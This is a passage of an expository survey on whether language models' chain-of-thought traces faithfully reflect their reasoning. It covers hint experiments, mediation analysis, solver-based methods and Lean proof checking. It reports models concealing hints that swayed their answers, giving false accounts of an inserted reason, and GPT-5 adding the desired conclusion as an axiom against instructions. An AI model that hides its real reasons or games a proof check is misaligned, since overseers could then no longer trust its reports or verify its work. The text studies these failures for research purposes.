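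A high score at k = 16 doesn't mean that a typical trace mentions the hint. Suppose 32 samples switch and only 4 of them mention the hint. A user who sees one trace has a 12.5% chance of reading about the hint, but faithful@16 is about 95%. Zaman and Srivastava reply that if models mentioned hints at random, the score should climb in a similar way for every type of hint, and it doesn't. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because a hint that models almost never mention will also produce a nearly flat line. The experiment does show that Gemma can sometimes express the professor's influence, so when a trace omits it, the reason is not always that the model can't express it.

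#### Tracing the hint's influence

Their best argument uses causal mediation analysis, which splits the effect of a change into the part that passes through an intermediate stage and the part that goes around it. Here the change is the added hint, and the intermediate stage is the trace. The researchers run the model on the plain question x, which gives a trace c, and on the hinted question x_h, which gives a trace c_h that doesn't mention the hint. They then give the model one version of the question with the other version's trace, and record the probability p that it assigns to the hinted answer.

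direct effect = average of p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = average of p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)

The direct effect is the change in the model's answer when the hint is added to the prompt but the trace is still the one the model wrote without the hint. The indirect effect is the change when the prompt has no hint but the trace is the one the model wrote after reading the hint. With invented numbers for the cancer question, suppose the probability of "fish" is 10% when the model has the plain question and the trace it wrote for that question. If adding the professor to the prompt raises the probability to 30% with the same trace, the direct effect is 20 percentage points. If using the trace that argues for fish raises it from 10% to 45% with no professor in the prompt, the indirect effect is 35 points.

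With the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on every question set. It was often about as large as the direct effect, and for one Llama model it was larger on two of the three sets. Metadata that contained the answer had a mainly direct effect, while the black squares worked mainly through the trace. Some of the influence came from lowering the probability of the other options. Results for the larger models were more mixed, and for Qwen-3-32B the metadata traces reduced the probability of the hinted answer.

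One weakness is the AI judge that decided whether a trace mentioned the hint. It had a precision of 36% and a recall of 31%, so it produced many false positives and false negatives. But Zaman and Srivastava's findings held when they repeated the three-dots and unlearning tests on traces that contained none of the hint's words.

So a trace can pass on a hint's influence without mentioning the hint. In the cancer example, the professor's opinion leads the model to write an argument about fish, and that argument then helps cause the answer. But a reader can't learn from the trace that the model would have argued for obesity if nobody had mentioned a professor. Barez and colleagues would call this trace unfaithful because they count completeness as part of faithfulness, while Zaman and Srivastava would call it faithful but incomplete. Much of their disagreement is over the word "faithful", and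 both recommend testing traces with causal methods.

### What should anyone expect from a trace?

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist made an earlier defence of traces in an internet forum post, *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* (2024). The post argues that researchers test whether the answer depends on the trace alone, which people don't expect even of each other's explanations. People's decisions also depend on more than they mention when they explain themselves, partly because they aren't aware of every influence and partly because a full list would be enormous.

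The essay is especially good on experiments that edit a trace and check whether the answer follows. In its analogy, someone asks you what language people speak in Paris, and a machine takes over your voice and makes you say that Paris is in France and everyone in France speaks Italian. You regain control for the last word, and if you say "French", the experimenter records you as unfaithful to your reasoning. A model that answers correctly despite a false step inserted by a researcher may be doing the same thing. This is a fair warning about the edited step suggested earlier for the Stella puzzle. It may also explain why larger models look less faithful on such tests, since they can more often answer correctly without the trace.

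The hint test avoids this problem because the model writes the whole trace itself. The point about human explanations applies to it only partly. The mention of the professor is the only difference between a prompt that gets "obesity" and one that gets "fish", rather than one of a thousand small influences, and we would expect a person to mention something like that. The essay also suggested that the traces in Turpin and colleagues' study stayed roughly constant while the answers changed, but its author later added a note that this was wrong.

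Nostalgebraist's positive argument is that when a model needs its trace as a scratchpad for a hard problem, its partial results have to go through the written text, which is in a language we can read. Nostalgebraist argues that other methods of studying a network's internals yield results that are harder to read and can mislead in similar ways, but does expect unfaithful traces when training gives a model an incentive not to reveal its reasoning. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), a post by the evaluation organisation METR, reports experiments suggesting that traces might contain enough information for developers to monitor their models.

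### Text inserted into the trace

In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied causes that do appear in the trace. They asked three models for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, using 50 requests for which one item almost always appeared. In this example, the item was Albert Einstein. They then inserted a sentence into the model's trace, written as if it were the model's own thought, and let the model continue. The sentence gave either an "extreme" reason for rejecting Einstein, hatred for humans, or a "plausible" one, that pseudoscientific groups had misused his name.

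Without the insertion, the expected item appeared in more than 99% of lists. With the extreme sentence, that share fell to 26% for DeepSeek-R1 and about 8% for two Qwen models. The plausible sentence had less effect on R1, which still included the item 44% of the time. This shows that text in a trace can change an answer, but it is weaker evidence that ordinary steps do so, because the inserted sentence was effectively an instruction to leave something out. The lists were also matters of opinion, so the models did not face the choice between consistency and truth that the Paris example posed.

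The researchers then asked each model why it hadn't mentioned Einstein. After an extreme sentence, R1 gave the inserted reason in 5% of replies, the larger Qwen model in 18% and the smaller one in 1%. After a plausible sentence, the shares were 35%, 71% and 14%. Most of the other replies offered a different reason, for example that the list favoured a diversity of fields, rather than flatly denying the inserted thought.

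Some of these rates are probably too low. A reply counted as disclosure only if it restated the inserted reason and presented it as the model's own. Hao and colleagues also asked the question for all 30,000 samples, including those where the list still contained the item, so there was no omission to explain. If all of R1's disclosures came from lists that omitted the item, its disclosure rate for those lists would be about 63% after plausible sentences, instead of 35%. The same correction would raise its rate after extreme sentences only to about 7%, which is still low.

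Hao and colleagues also found that the smaller Qwen model's internal activity during these explanations correlated with patterns associated with flattery and, less strongly, dishonesty. This is weak evidence of a motive, because the correlations they highlight are the highest among the 50 requests and a pattern labelled "evil" scored above dishonesty. The behaviour is clear enough without a known motive. Here the trace did contain the cause and the model's later explanation was unreliable, so asking a model to explain its answer can't replace reading the trace.

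### Can anyone spot an unfaithful trace?

These experiments all compare many runs, but a user usually has one trace and wants to know whether to believe it. *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is a test for this situation. Two experts labelled more than 1,000 traces by four models on questions about logic, mathematics, biology and common misconceptions. They looked for signs that a model had justified an answer it had already chosen, or that its steps did not connect. The most common sign was a skipped step.

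The experts judged about a third of the traces unfaithful, including 23% of those with a correct answer and 52% of those with a wrong one. A correct answer is some, but not strong, evidence that the trace is faithful. Nearly half of the traces with wrong answers seemed to show accurately how the model had gone wrong.

Shen and colleagues compared eleven automatic methods for finding the unfaithful traces. They scored each method by F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and is high only if the method catches most unfaithful traces and raises few false alarms. An AI judge that read the whole trace usually did best. On traces by Llama 3.1, its F1 averaged about 74 across the four subjects, compared with 57 for inserting mistakes to see if the answer changed and 40 for random guessing. Methods based on the model's token probabilities performed inconsistently. On traces by Gemini 2.5 Flash, a stronger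 model, the judge's average fell to 47, barely above the 46 for cutting the trace short and asking for the answer early.

The researchers conclude that stronger models write more deceptively plausible traces. They may be right, but some of the drop comes from the measure, because F1 tends to fall when there are fewer unfaithful traces to find. Guessing also scored lower on Gemini, at 23.

More fundamentally, nobody knows what these models actually did. The experts relied on visible signs in the text, and an AI judge reads the same text, so its high score measures its agreement with careful readers. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that human assessors can only measure plausibility, and the same limit applies to the AI judge. A fluent argument about fish, prompted by a professor it never mentions, could satisfy both. A method that edits the trace at least tests the model, but this benchmark would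 mark it wrong if it detected a problem that no reader could see.

### Incomplete traces and false ones

A trace is incomplete if it omits a cause but its steps still helped produce the answer, and false if it presents steps as the route to the answer when the model got there some other way. The hint test cannot separate the two because it counts both as a failure to mention the hint. Suppose the professor's opinion makes the model look for arguments about fish, and those arguments lead it to answer C. The trace is then incomplete. If the opinion instead settles the answer at once, and the model would have chosen C whatever it wrote next, the trace is false, even if it matches the first one word for word.

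Mediation analysis can distinguish false explanations from incomplete ones, at least on average. A trace is closer to a false explanation when most of a hint's effect bypasses it, as generally happened with the metadata, and closer to an incomplete one when most of the effect passes through it, as with the black squares. Many traces will be a mixture. The trace with the miscalculated hypotenuse belongs with the false ones, because the model did not use the number it had worked out.

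An engineer can correct a model's answer by correcting the steps in its trace if the trace is merely incomplete, but not if it is false. Either kind of trace will mislead someone who wants to predict what the model will do without the professor's hint.

Checking the steps would catch some of these traces. If the hinted answer is wrong, no valid argument from true premises can lead to it, so the trace that concludes "fish" must contain a mistake. But some of the hints that Chen and colleagues used were correct. If a model would have answered "red meat" and a professor's hint changes its answer to "obesity", its trace can be valid throughout and still leave out the reason for the change. One proposed remedy is to have a program compute the answer from the trace, so that the hint can affect the answer only by changing the trace.

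## Faithful Chain-of-Thought: answers computed from a written program

*Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues, 2023) describes a system in which a language model translates the question into a program and a solver runs the program to get the answer.

Lyu and colleagues wanted to prevent traces like one about John, who has 13 Lego sets, sells them at $15 each to buy eight video games at $20 each, and has $5 left. The problem asks how many sets he still has. He needed $165, so he sold 11 sets and has 2. The model wrote that he got $195 for his sets, then that he must have had $200 in total, and answered 0. Lyu and colleagues call this unfaithful because 0 appears nowhere in the steps. One could reply that 0 follows from the claim that he sold all 13. Rereading the text can't settle this, but running a program shows whether its steps produce 0.

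### Claire's omelets, from text to result

Claire makes a three-egg omelet every morning. How many dozens of eggs will she eat in four weeks? A model answering directly wrote 12. With an ordinary chain of thought, it calculated 21 eggs a week and 84 in four weeks, then answered 84 without converting to dozens.

The Faithful Chain-of-Thought prompt contained eight other questions, each followed by a Python program that solves it. The model followed this pattern and wrote a program for the question about Claire. The table shows this program with shortened names.

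| Subquestion in the comment | Code | Value when run |
|---|---|---|
| Eggs in a dozen | dozen = 12 | 12 |
| Eggs in an omelet | omelet = 3 | 3 |
| Omelets in a week | weekly = 7 | 7 |
| Eggs in a week | eggs = weekly * omelet | 21 |
| Eggs in four weeks | total = eggs * 4 | 84 |
| Dozens in four weeks | answer = total / dozen | 7 |

The model wrote only the first two columns, and a Python interpreter produced the third, including the answer, 7. Each comment also lists the earlier subquestions it depends on and some support, which can be a phrase from the question or outside knowledge. For the seven omelets, the support is that a week has seven days. The comment omits the other half of the reason, that Claire makes an omelet every morning, but the code is still right.

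Other tasks need other languages, such as PDDL for planning. Suppose a user asks a household robot to throw away a spilled coke and bring something to clean with. The model writes a PDDL goal in which the coke is in the trash and a sponge is with the user. A planner then finds eight actions that achieve this goal. The goal explains why the robot fetches a sponge, but not why the model chose a sponge instead of a towel.

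### What the equation guarantees

Call the question Q, the program Z, the solver E and the answer A. The model writes Z after reading Q, with some randomness, and the solver does the rest:

Z ~ p(Z | Q)

A = E(Z)

The solver is deterministic, so the same program always gives the same answer, and it receives nothing except Z. Z therefore fully determines A. Once we know the program, the question tells us nothing more about the answer:

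P(A | Q, Z) = P(A | Z)

This prevents the prompt from influencing the answer without going through the trace, which can happen with ordinary traces. If the prompt includes a professor's opinion, the opinion can change the answer only by changing the program. The model that calculated a hypotenuse of 16 and then added 13 could not have done so here, because the interpreter uses the number it has computed. The effect of an edit is also easy to predict. Changing the 12 in Claire's program to 10 changes the answer to 8.4.

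But the guarantee is narrower than the word "faithful" suggests. A program with the single line answer = 7 satisfies A = E(Z) as well as the six-line version does, because running it produces the answer, but it shows none of the reasoning about the eggs. The equation doesn't exclude such programs, although the examples in the prompt steer the model away from them and a reader would notice one.

The equation also doesn't explain why the model wrote this Z. The model may have arrived at 7 first and then written code to produce it, and the interpreter would still run that code. In a later thesis, Lyu describes the method as "stochastic translation" combined with symbolic problem-solving, and the guarantee covers only the problem-solving. The researchers' project page, ASSET Center's *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, lists making the translation stage more interpretable as an open challenge.

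MYCIN's trace was more informative in this respect because its rules stayed the same from one patient to the next. A doctor who had seen Rule 037 knew something about how the program would handle other patients. A language model, however, writes a new program for every question. Claire's program is a complete account of how the interpreter got 7, but it doesn't show whether the model will convert to dozens next time.

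### Comments beside the code

The trace mixes code with English comments. Lyu and colleagues include the comments to help users understand the reasoning, but Python ignores them. In the main experiments, nothing forced the comments and the code to agree. A comment could list a dozen as 12 eggs while the line below it set the value to 10, and a user who read only the English would misunderstand the computation. MYCIN filled in its English templates from the rules it ran, so its explanations matched those rules.

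The comments do have some influence on the answer, because the model usually writes each one before the code it belongs to and so reads it as input when writing that code. Editing a comment after the program is finished can't change the answer, but editing it before the model writes the next line might. This influence passes through the language model, so it is no more guaranteed than the influence of a step in an ordinary chain of thought.

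This matters most when the hard part of the reasoning is in the comments. To answer whether a pear would sink in water, the model first writes in English that a pear has a density of about 0.6 grams per cubic centimetre and water a density of 1. It copies both numbers into Datalog, a logic programming language, with a rule that the answer is yes only if the pear is denser. The interpreter compares 0.6 with 1 and returns no. The hard part is the pear's density, which the model supplies from memory and the interpreter does not check. If the model had first reached the answer that pears float and then picked a density to match, it could have written the same program.

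Lyu and colleagues tested the method in early 2023 with Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, and it beat ordinary chain of thought on nine of ten question sets. Accuracy rose by an average of 4.4 points on mathematical word problems, 1.9 on planning, 4.0 on questions that combine several facts, and 18.1 on working out family relationships from short stories. The weak case was StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that, like the one about the pear, depend on background knowledge. These results are old, so the size of the gains is weak evidence about current models. The pattern still makes sense, because an interpreter can do the calculations but can't supply a missing fact.

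### Logic-LM: the solver finds the steps

Claire's program lists operations in an order the model chose. In *LOGIC-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023), the model only describes the problem, and a solver works out how to solve it. *LOGIC-LM* uses four solvers, each for a different type of logic problem.

In one of their examples, Karen binge-watches every popular Netflix show, and she downloads a Netflix show if and only if she binge-watches it. *Black Mirror* is a Netflix show that she does not download. Is it popular? GPT-4 translated the main sentences like this:

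- ∀x (NetflixShow(x) ∧ Popular(x) → BingeWatch(karen, x))
- ∀x (NetflixShow(x) ∧ BingeWatch(karen, x) ↔ Download(karen, x))
- NetflixShow(blackMirror) ∧ ¬Download(karen, blackMirror)

The last two formulas imply that Karen doesn't binge-watch *Black Mirror*. The first implies that she would if it were popular, so it isn't popular. The system correctly answered "false". The second formula is slightly too strong, because it also implies that Karen downloads nothing except Netflix shows. If the puzzle had mentioned a podcast on her phone, the solver would have concluded that the podcast was a Netflix show. This error doesn't affect the answer here, and few readers would notice it.

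Pan and colleagues write that the reasoning is faithful "as long as the problem formulation is correct". This condition mixes faithful explanation with faithful translation, because the solver's result follows from the formulas even when the formulas mistranslate the user's question.

Logic-LM also has a step after the solver that puts the result into words. Sometimes a fixed rule is enough, such as one that maps a proved statement to "true". For other problems, the solver returns something like {convertible: 1, tractor: 2, minivan: 3}, and a language model may have to turn that into a sentence about which vehicle is the oldest. With this step, the equation becomes A = I(E(Z)), where I interprets the result. If I is a language model, the guarantee covers only E(Z), because the model can misread the solver's output. *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops* (2026) examines this gap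 between a solver's result and a model's wording of it.

#### When the formulas do not run

A solver returns nothing if the formulas break its grammar. In those cases Logic-LM falls back on an ordinary chain of thought. The results with GPT-4 show how often this happened, before any attempt at repair:

| Problem set | Formulas that ran | Accuracy when they ran | Overall accuracy | Ordinary chain of thought |
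|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA (invented-word puzzles) | 100.0% | 83.2% | 83.2% | 98.8% |
| ProofWriter (deductions from stated rules) | 99.0% | 79.6% | 79.7% | 68.1% |
| LogicalDeduction (ordering objects) | 100.0% | 87.6% | 87.6% | 75.3% |
| FOLIO (expert-written problems) | 79.9% | 80.4% | 78.9% | 70.6% |
| AR-LSAT (law school admission test) | 32.6% | 60.0% | 43.0% | 35.1% |

On the law school questions, about two thirds of the answers came from the fallback, so A = E(Z) did not apply to them. Judging from the figures, those answers were right about 35% of the time, roughly as often as with chain of thought alone. The overall score of 43.0% therefore combines a minority of computed answers with a majority that the model wrote itself. A user would need to know which kind they had received, which the overall score does not show.

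On the invented-word puzzles, by contrast, every formula ran, but about one answer in six was wrong, and GPT-4 did much better by reasoning in English. Since the solver follows its rules, the errors most likely came from the translation. Pan and colleagues write that their method beat chain of thought on all five sets, but their results for these puzzles contradict that. The later system by Xu and colleagues, with GPT-4o as translator, got almost all such puzzles right, so the weakness was in the earlier translations rather than the approach.

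Pan and colleagues tried to repair formulas by giving the model the solver's error message and asking for a new version. On FOLIO, this raised the share of formulas that ran from 79.9% to 85.8%, but accuracy among those that ran slipped from 80.4% to 79.9%. An error message can point to a syntax error. In another failure, GPT-4 confused "below" with "above" and wrote the constraint Dan > Eve, but the solver reported no error because the formula's syntax was valid.

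Solvers helped most on problems that need long proofs. On ProofWriter, Logic-LM's advantage over chain of thought grew from 7.1% on problems that need no inference to 39.4% on the deepest ones. A longer proof gives the solver more work but doesn't make the sentences much harder to translate. So the solver did most of the reasoning on the problems where the method works best, and the solver's derivation is not a record of how the language model reasons.

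### What later systems changed

Translators can fail by leaving out facts as well as by getting them wrong. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025), a survey, gives an example with two premises: a person who reads a book gains knowledge, and Harry read *Walden*. People conclude that Harry gained knowledge. A solver given a literal translation returns "uncertain" because no formula establishes that Harry is a person or that *Walden* is a book. The translator in the clinical-trial example made the opposite mistake by adding consent that the patient's description did not mention. A good translator has to add some unstated facts and leave out others, and the solver can't determine which ones to add.

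One response is to translate the question several times and take the most frequent answer, as *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes. This helps if the translations go wrong in different ways, but it doesn't correct a mistake that most of them share. It also complicates the explanation, since the answer depends on several programs, some of which may give a different answer. *HyperLogic* (2026), a set of hard logic problems in Chinese, used independent translations by two models and review by human experts, but the paper still warns that both models may have misread a problem in the same way. The section on Lean proofs covers measured rates of translation error.

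*SymbolLKG* (Fan, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) adds a graph between the question and the program. A language model first turns the text into this graph, in which every rule and constraint is a separate node linked to the things it applies to. The system searches the graph for nodes related to the question, and a language model filters these nodes for relevance. A language model then picks one of three solvers, whereas Logic-LM used a fixed solver for each problem set. The model writes code for the chosen solver, with up to three retries if the code fails.

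Their example from the law school test shows what a user could inspect. A firm has four offices, each with one computer and one printer, and each machine was bought in 1987, 1988 or 1989. No printer is older than the computer in its office. Computer 2 was bought in the same year as printer 1, and computer 3 in the same year as printer 4. Computers 2 and 3 were bought in different years, and computer 1 and printer 3 were bought in 1988. The problem is to find what could be true if computer 3 is older than printer 3.

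Computer 3 must be from 1987, so printer 4 and computer 4 are too. Computer 2 can't be from 1987, because its year differs from computer 3's. The only one of the five options left is that computer 2 could be from 1988.

The system's log shows that the language model dropped the rule about computer 2 and printer 1 when it removed irrelevant nodes. This was harmless because the answer is the same without that rule. But if the model had dropped a rule that mattered, and no later step had restored it, the solver would have correctly solved a different puzzle. The log is an improvement for a user who wants to check, because it lists what the model kept and discarded. It doesn't give the model's reasons for discarding a rule, and the prompt for this step tells the model not to explain.

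Fan and colleagues report that SymbolLKG averaged 78.7% accuracy on the five problem sets, compared with 74.5% for Logic-LM. The comparison is weak because their figures for Logic-LM and chain of thought are the ones Pan and colleagues published for GPT-4 in 2023. SymbolLKG ran on Llama-3.3-70B, a later model from Meta, so some of the difference may come from the model. SymbolLKG also did worse than Logic-LM on FOLIO and ProofWriter. Its largest gains were on the invented-word puzzles, where it got every answer right, and on the law school questions, where it reached 57.9%.

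SymbolLKG's guarantees depend on the type of question. When a question requires facts from several documents, the system adds the relevant part of the graph to the original text, and a language model writes the answer from both. The model can ignore the graph and answer from the text alone, so A = E(Z) doesn't hold.

Fan and colleagues, like Pan and colleagues before them, identify translation as a bottleneck. Models that do the solver's work themselves lack even the guarantee that a conclusion follows from its premises. A later section covers these models.

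### Checking a trace after the model has answered

Symbols can also be added after the answer. The model writes an ordinary chain of thought and answers, and a program then translates the chain of thought into logic and checks it. Deleting the formulas would not change the answer, because they were not used to produce it.

*VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) checks traces this way. One of its questions is whether Charlie, who was born in 2005 and lives with a parent, qualifies for benefits in 2023. The supplied text gives the rule that a child qualifies if they are under 21 and live with a parent. *VeriCoT* translates each step of the trace into logic and looks in the question, the supplied text and common sense for premises that imply it. Here it needs the commonsense premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus their birth year. Charlie is therefore at most 18,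 and the steps pass.

A reader can check the listed premises and reject any that are false. The premises justify the conclusion about Charlie, but the model may have reached it without them. Feng and colleagues also used the checks as a training signal, which increased the share of models' traces that were logically consistent by 18% in relative terms. This kind of training improves the justifications but could leave the link between trace and answer unchanged.

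#### NSF-CoT: which facts did the step rely on?

Pramanik, Maliha and colleagues (2026), in *NSF-CoT*, try to include the cause in the check. Their method is for questions that come with a set of facts. In an invented example, the facts are that all metals conduct electricity, steel is a metal, a certain spoon is steel, and the spoon is shiny. The model's trace contains the step "the spoon conducts electricity".

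The method first turns the facts and the step into simple logical statements, such as steel(spoon) and conducts(spoon). It then estimates which facts the model relied on when it wrote the step, using counterfactual attribution, which examines how the output would have differed if part of the input had been different. Suppose it estimates that the model relied only on the spoon being shiny.

The method then checks the step with a solver and a language model that judges whether one statement follows from another. It gives the step three scores:

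- Groundedness: do all the facts together support the step? They do, because the spoon is steel and steel is a metal.
- Validity: do the facts that the model relied on support the step? They don't, because shiny things need not conduct electricity.
- Utility: does the step help to reach the final answer? That depends on the question.

These give a combined faithfulness score. Pramanik and colleagues count a step as valid if it follows from the premises the model used, rather than the premises supplied. The step about the spoon follows from the premises supplied, so it is valid in the usual sense.

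This is a better test of the model than a logical check alone, and it would catch a sound argument that the model wrote for a bad reason. The advantage comes mainly from the counterfactual estimate, which is an experiment on the model, because a solver cannot detect what the model relied on. If the estimate is wrong, the solver will check the step against the wrong facts.

The combined score rewards good reasoning as well as accurate reporting. If the trace reads "the spoon is shiny, so it conducts electricity", and the model did reason that way, the trace is a faithful explanation of bad reasoning, but its second step would score badly on validity. A low score can therefore mean either that the trace misreports the model's reasoning or that the model reasoned badly, and someone trying to fix the system would want to know which.

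Pramanik and colleagues report that NSF-CoT consistently did better than causal mediation, tests that disturb the trace, and monitoring of the model's behaviour on three question sets, OpenBookQA, QASC and HotpotQA. They also found steps that harmed the model's final decision. Comparing these methods requires a standard for which traces are really unfaithful. The expert labels in FaithCoT-Bench showed that a standard based on reading the text mostly captures how convincing a trace is.

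### Explanations that another system can execute

*TRUE* (Yang, 2026) proposes a different check, giving the steps to a second system to see whether it can get the answer from them. In what Yang calls an executable explanation, each step names an operation and the quantities it uses, but the explanation may not contain intermediate results or the final answer. For Claire, the steps might be to multiply the three eggs by seven mornings, multiply by four weeks, and divide by twelve.

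The second system is a "blind" executor, which receives the steps without the question. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, interprets the steps, and conventional tools do the arithmetic and apply rules. If the executor recovers the correct answer, Yang calls the explanation trustworthy. The one-line program `answer = 7` would fail this test because it gives the answer away. In that respect, the test is stricter than A = E(Z).

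Yang tested it on six question sets with 200 questions each. The main measure is the share of a model's correct answers that the executor could also recover. Averaged over four ways of prompting the model, this share was 98.1% for grade-school arithmetic and 95.4% for harder mathematics, but only 38.5% for HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from several articles. With ordinary chain-of-thought prompts, the model answered 64 of the 200 HotpotQA questions correctly, and the executor recovered 27 of those answers. Yang attributes the low share to the questions needing outside facts that the steps don't contain. The pear example had a similar problem, since the program's answer could only be as accurate as the density the model remembered.

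On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, the style of the prompt also affected how many of the model's correct answers the executor could recover, though it had little effect on accuracy. The model got 71.5% right with a chain of thought and 70.0% right when the prompt told it to make a plan first. The executor recovered 96% of the correct answers in the first case and 46% in the second.

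Yang goes too far in treating the unrecovered share as a measure of unfaithfulness. Suppose a plan contains the step "apply the seating rules to Alice". The executor fails because it was not given the rules, but the model had them in its prompt and may have done exactly what the step describes. The explanation is incomplete for a reader who lacks the question, but most users have the question.

Passing does not prove faithfulness either. If a model chose its answer first and then wrote correct, complete steps to fit it, those steps would pass. An argument for the answer "obesity" that a professor's hint had prompted could also pass.

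Requiring the recovered answer to be correct causes another problem. Claire's ordinary trace multiplied 3 by 7 and then by 4, and the model answered 84. An executor would also get 84 from those steps, so they account for the model's answer very well. The trace still fails Yang's definition because the correct answer is 7. That is reasonable for someone who needs a reliable solution, but an engineer who wants to know why the model didn't convert to dozens would learn more from the rejected trace.

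Yang also compared seven models, including GPT-5-nano, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two versions of Qwen3.5. GPT-4o-mini was the executor for all of them. It generally got more correct answers from the steps that stronger models wrote, up to 98% of all questions on harder mathematics. A pass therefore shows that GPT-4o-mini, with its tools, can reach the answer by following the steps. Testing whether Qwen itself followed the steps it wrote would require experiments on Qwen.

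## Proofs checked in Lean: what the check covers

Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A language model writing in Lean has to find the proof itself, whereas in Logic-LM the model only described the problem and a solver found the derivation.

Lean is the most popular such language among mathematicians, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026). Leo de Moura developed it at Microsoft in 2013. Its users have since built a shared library, mathlib, with nearly 300,000 theorems that anyone can cite in a new proof. Until recently, people had to write formal proofs by hand. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 years of human work in total. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its AI had written a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million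 lines long, in 11 days.

### What the kernel checks

An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof. A theorem consists of a statement and a proof, which is an expression that derives the statement from axioms and earlier theorems. A small program called the kernel checks that every step of the proof follows the rules.

Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, give models this example. The cat is blue, and anyone who is blue is nice, so the cat is nice. Leaving out the lines that introduce the names, the Lean version reads:

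```
axiom T1 : Blue Cat
axiom R1 : ∀ x : obj, Blue x → Nice x
theorem cat_nice : Nice Cat := R1 Cat T1
```

The proof is the part after `:=`. `R1 Cat` puts the cat in place of x, which gives "if the cat is blue, the cat is nice". `T1` supplies "the cat is blue". Together they prove `Nice Cat`, which is what the theorem states, so the kernel accepts the proof. This is the same modus ponens step as in the Stella puzzle.

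In another of their examples, the cat is blue and anyone who is nice is red. Is the cat red? Nothing follows, because no premise makes the cat nice. But suppose a model adds a line of its own:

```
axiom T1 : Blue Cat
axiom R1 : ∀ x : obj, Nice x → Red x
axiom h : Red Cat
theorem cat_red : Red Cat := h
```

The kernel accepts this too, because "the cat is red" follows from "the cat is red". The kernel has no access to the English premises, so it can't detect that `h` is not among them.

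Lean has a command that lists every axiom a proof depends on. This is a strong safeguard in ordinary mathematics, where any axiom other than the three standard ones named in the Lean manual is a reason to look closer. It is much weaker in a logic puzzle, because the premises are axioms that the model wrote. For the cat puzzle, the command lists `T1` and `R1` for an honest proof and `h` for the dishonest one, but somebody still has to compare the list with the English. More generally, according to a newer version of the Lean manual, Lean can establish that someone has proved a statement, "but not whether it is the intended statement".

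### Do models add the axioms they need?

Kim and colleagues tested whether models take advantage of this. They call a translation "gaming" if its errors allow a proof that a faithful translation would not. The definition depends only on the outcome, so they can apply it without knowing what the model was trying to do.

The study used 303 problems, 203 from FOLIO and 100 from Multi-LogiEval, whose problems take three to five steps of reasoning. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, and each ran every test three times. In the basic one-pass design, the model wrote the axioms, theorem and proof together, then answered true, false or uncertain. If Lean could not compile the code, the model saw the error messages and could revise it.

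Two variants put the model under pressure. In the first, the prompt specified which answer to prove, once "true" and once "false" for each problem, and allowed the model to report failure. The second added a hint that a literal translation "may not be sufficient" and removed the example of an honest failure.

The two-stage design separated translation from proof. First the model wrote the axioms and the theorem statement, with Lean's placeholder `sorry` where the proof should go. Then, in a second call, it received this code and the original English, with instructions to fill in the proof without changing the axioms.

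Kim and colleagues counted three warning signs:

- a proof that compiled but gave a wrong definite answer, meaning "true" or "false";
- successful proofs of both "true" and "false" for the same problem;
- a change to the axioms or the theorem between the two stages.

Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, then judged whether the translations in the flagged cases were faithful.

| Model and problems | Design | Compiled | Correct | Abstained | Correct when definite |
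|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, FOLIO | One-pass | 98.2% | 85.3% | 43.1% | 93.8% |
| | Two-stage | 81.6% | 69.9% | 26.9% | 70.5% |
| GPT-5, Multi-LogiEval | One-pass | 99.3% | 72.2% | 26.5% | 98.2% |
| | Two-stage | 89.7% | 59.1% | 35.0% | 90.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1, FOLIO | One-pass | 94.6% | 86.6% | 42.9% | 93.9% |
| | Two-stage | 85.7% | 76.4% | 36.7% | 78.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1, Multi-LogiEval | One-pass | 97.3% | 70.5% | 27.0% | 96.7% |
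| | Two-stage | 95.3% | 65.7% | 20.6% | 82.8% |

The figures after "Compiled" cover only the runs that compiled. A model counts as abstaining when it answered "uncertain". The one-pass rows are for the basic version, without pressure.

In these one-pass runs, the models mostly abstained when they could not find a proof. This is clearest on Multi-LogiEval, where "uncertain" is never the right answer. GPT-5 missed about 28% of those problems, nearly all by abstaining. On FOLIO, "uncertain" is correct for 34% of the problems, so an abstention rate of 43% is only moderately too high.

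Telling the models to prove a particular answer, with or without the hint, did not change this much. They still reported failure in 40% to 76% of cases. Kim and colleagues had the judge examine 124 wrong answers from the one-pass runs, and it rated the translation faithful in 95. A valid proof from a faithful translation shouldn't give a wrong answer, so the fault in those cases probably lies with the problem, its label or the judge. Some FOLIO problems have contradictory premises, from which Lean can prove anything. In one story, James both works and does not work in the lab. After Kim and colleagues removed eight such problems, at most four FOLIO problems in any test had proofs of both "true" and "false".

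The hint had some effect. The judge found 35% of the wrong answers unfaithful when the prompt included the hint and 16% when it didn't, though these percentages represent only 17 and 12 cases.

Kim and colleagues report no evidence of systematic gaming in one-pass generation. That is a fair reading, but their warning signs mostly catch bad translations that lead to wrong answers, so a bad translation with a right answer can go undetected. They sampled correct answers too, but the judge missed an error in six of the 50 decisions they checked by hand.

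### What separating the stages changed

Both models did worse in the two-stage runs, which locked the translation before the proof. On FOLIO problems whose correct answer is "uncertain", GPT-5 proved a definite answer 13 times in the basic one-pass runs and 90 times in the two-stage runs.

GPT-5 also added axioms in 107 of the 909 two-stage runs, despite the instruction to leave the existing ones alone. The judge classified 105 of these cases. In 59, GPT-5 had added the conclusion as an axiom, like `h` in the cat example. In 17 it had added common knowledge that the premises left out, in 13 something it had made up, and in 12 an axiom that contradicted the others.

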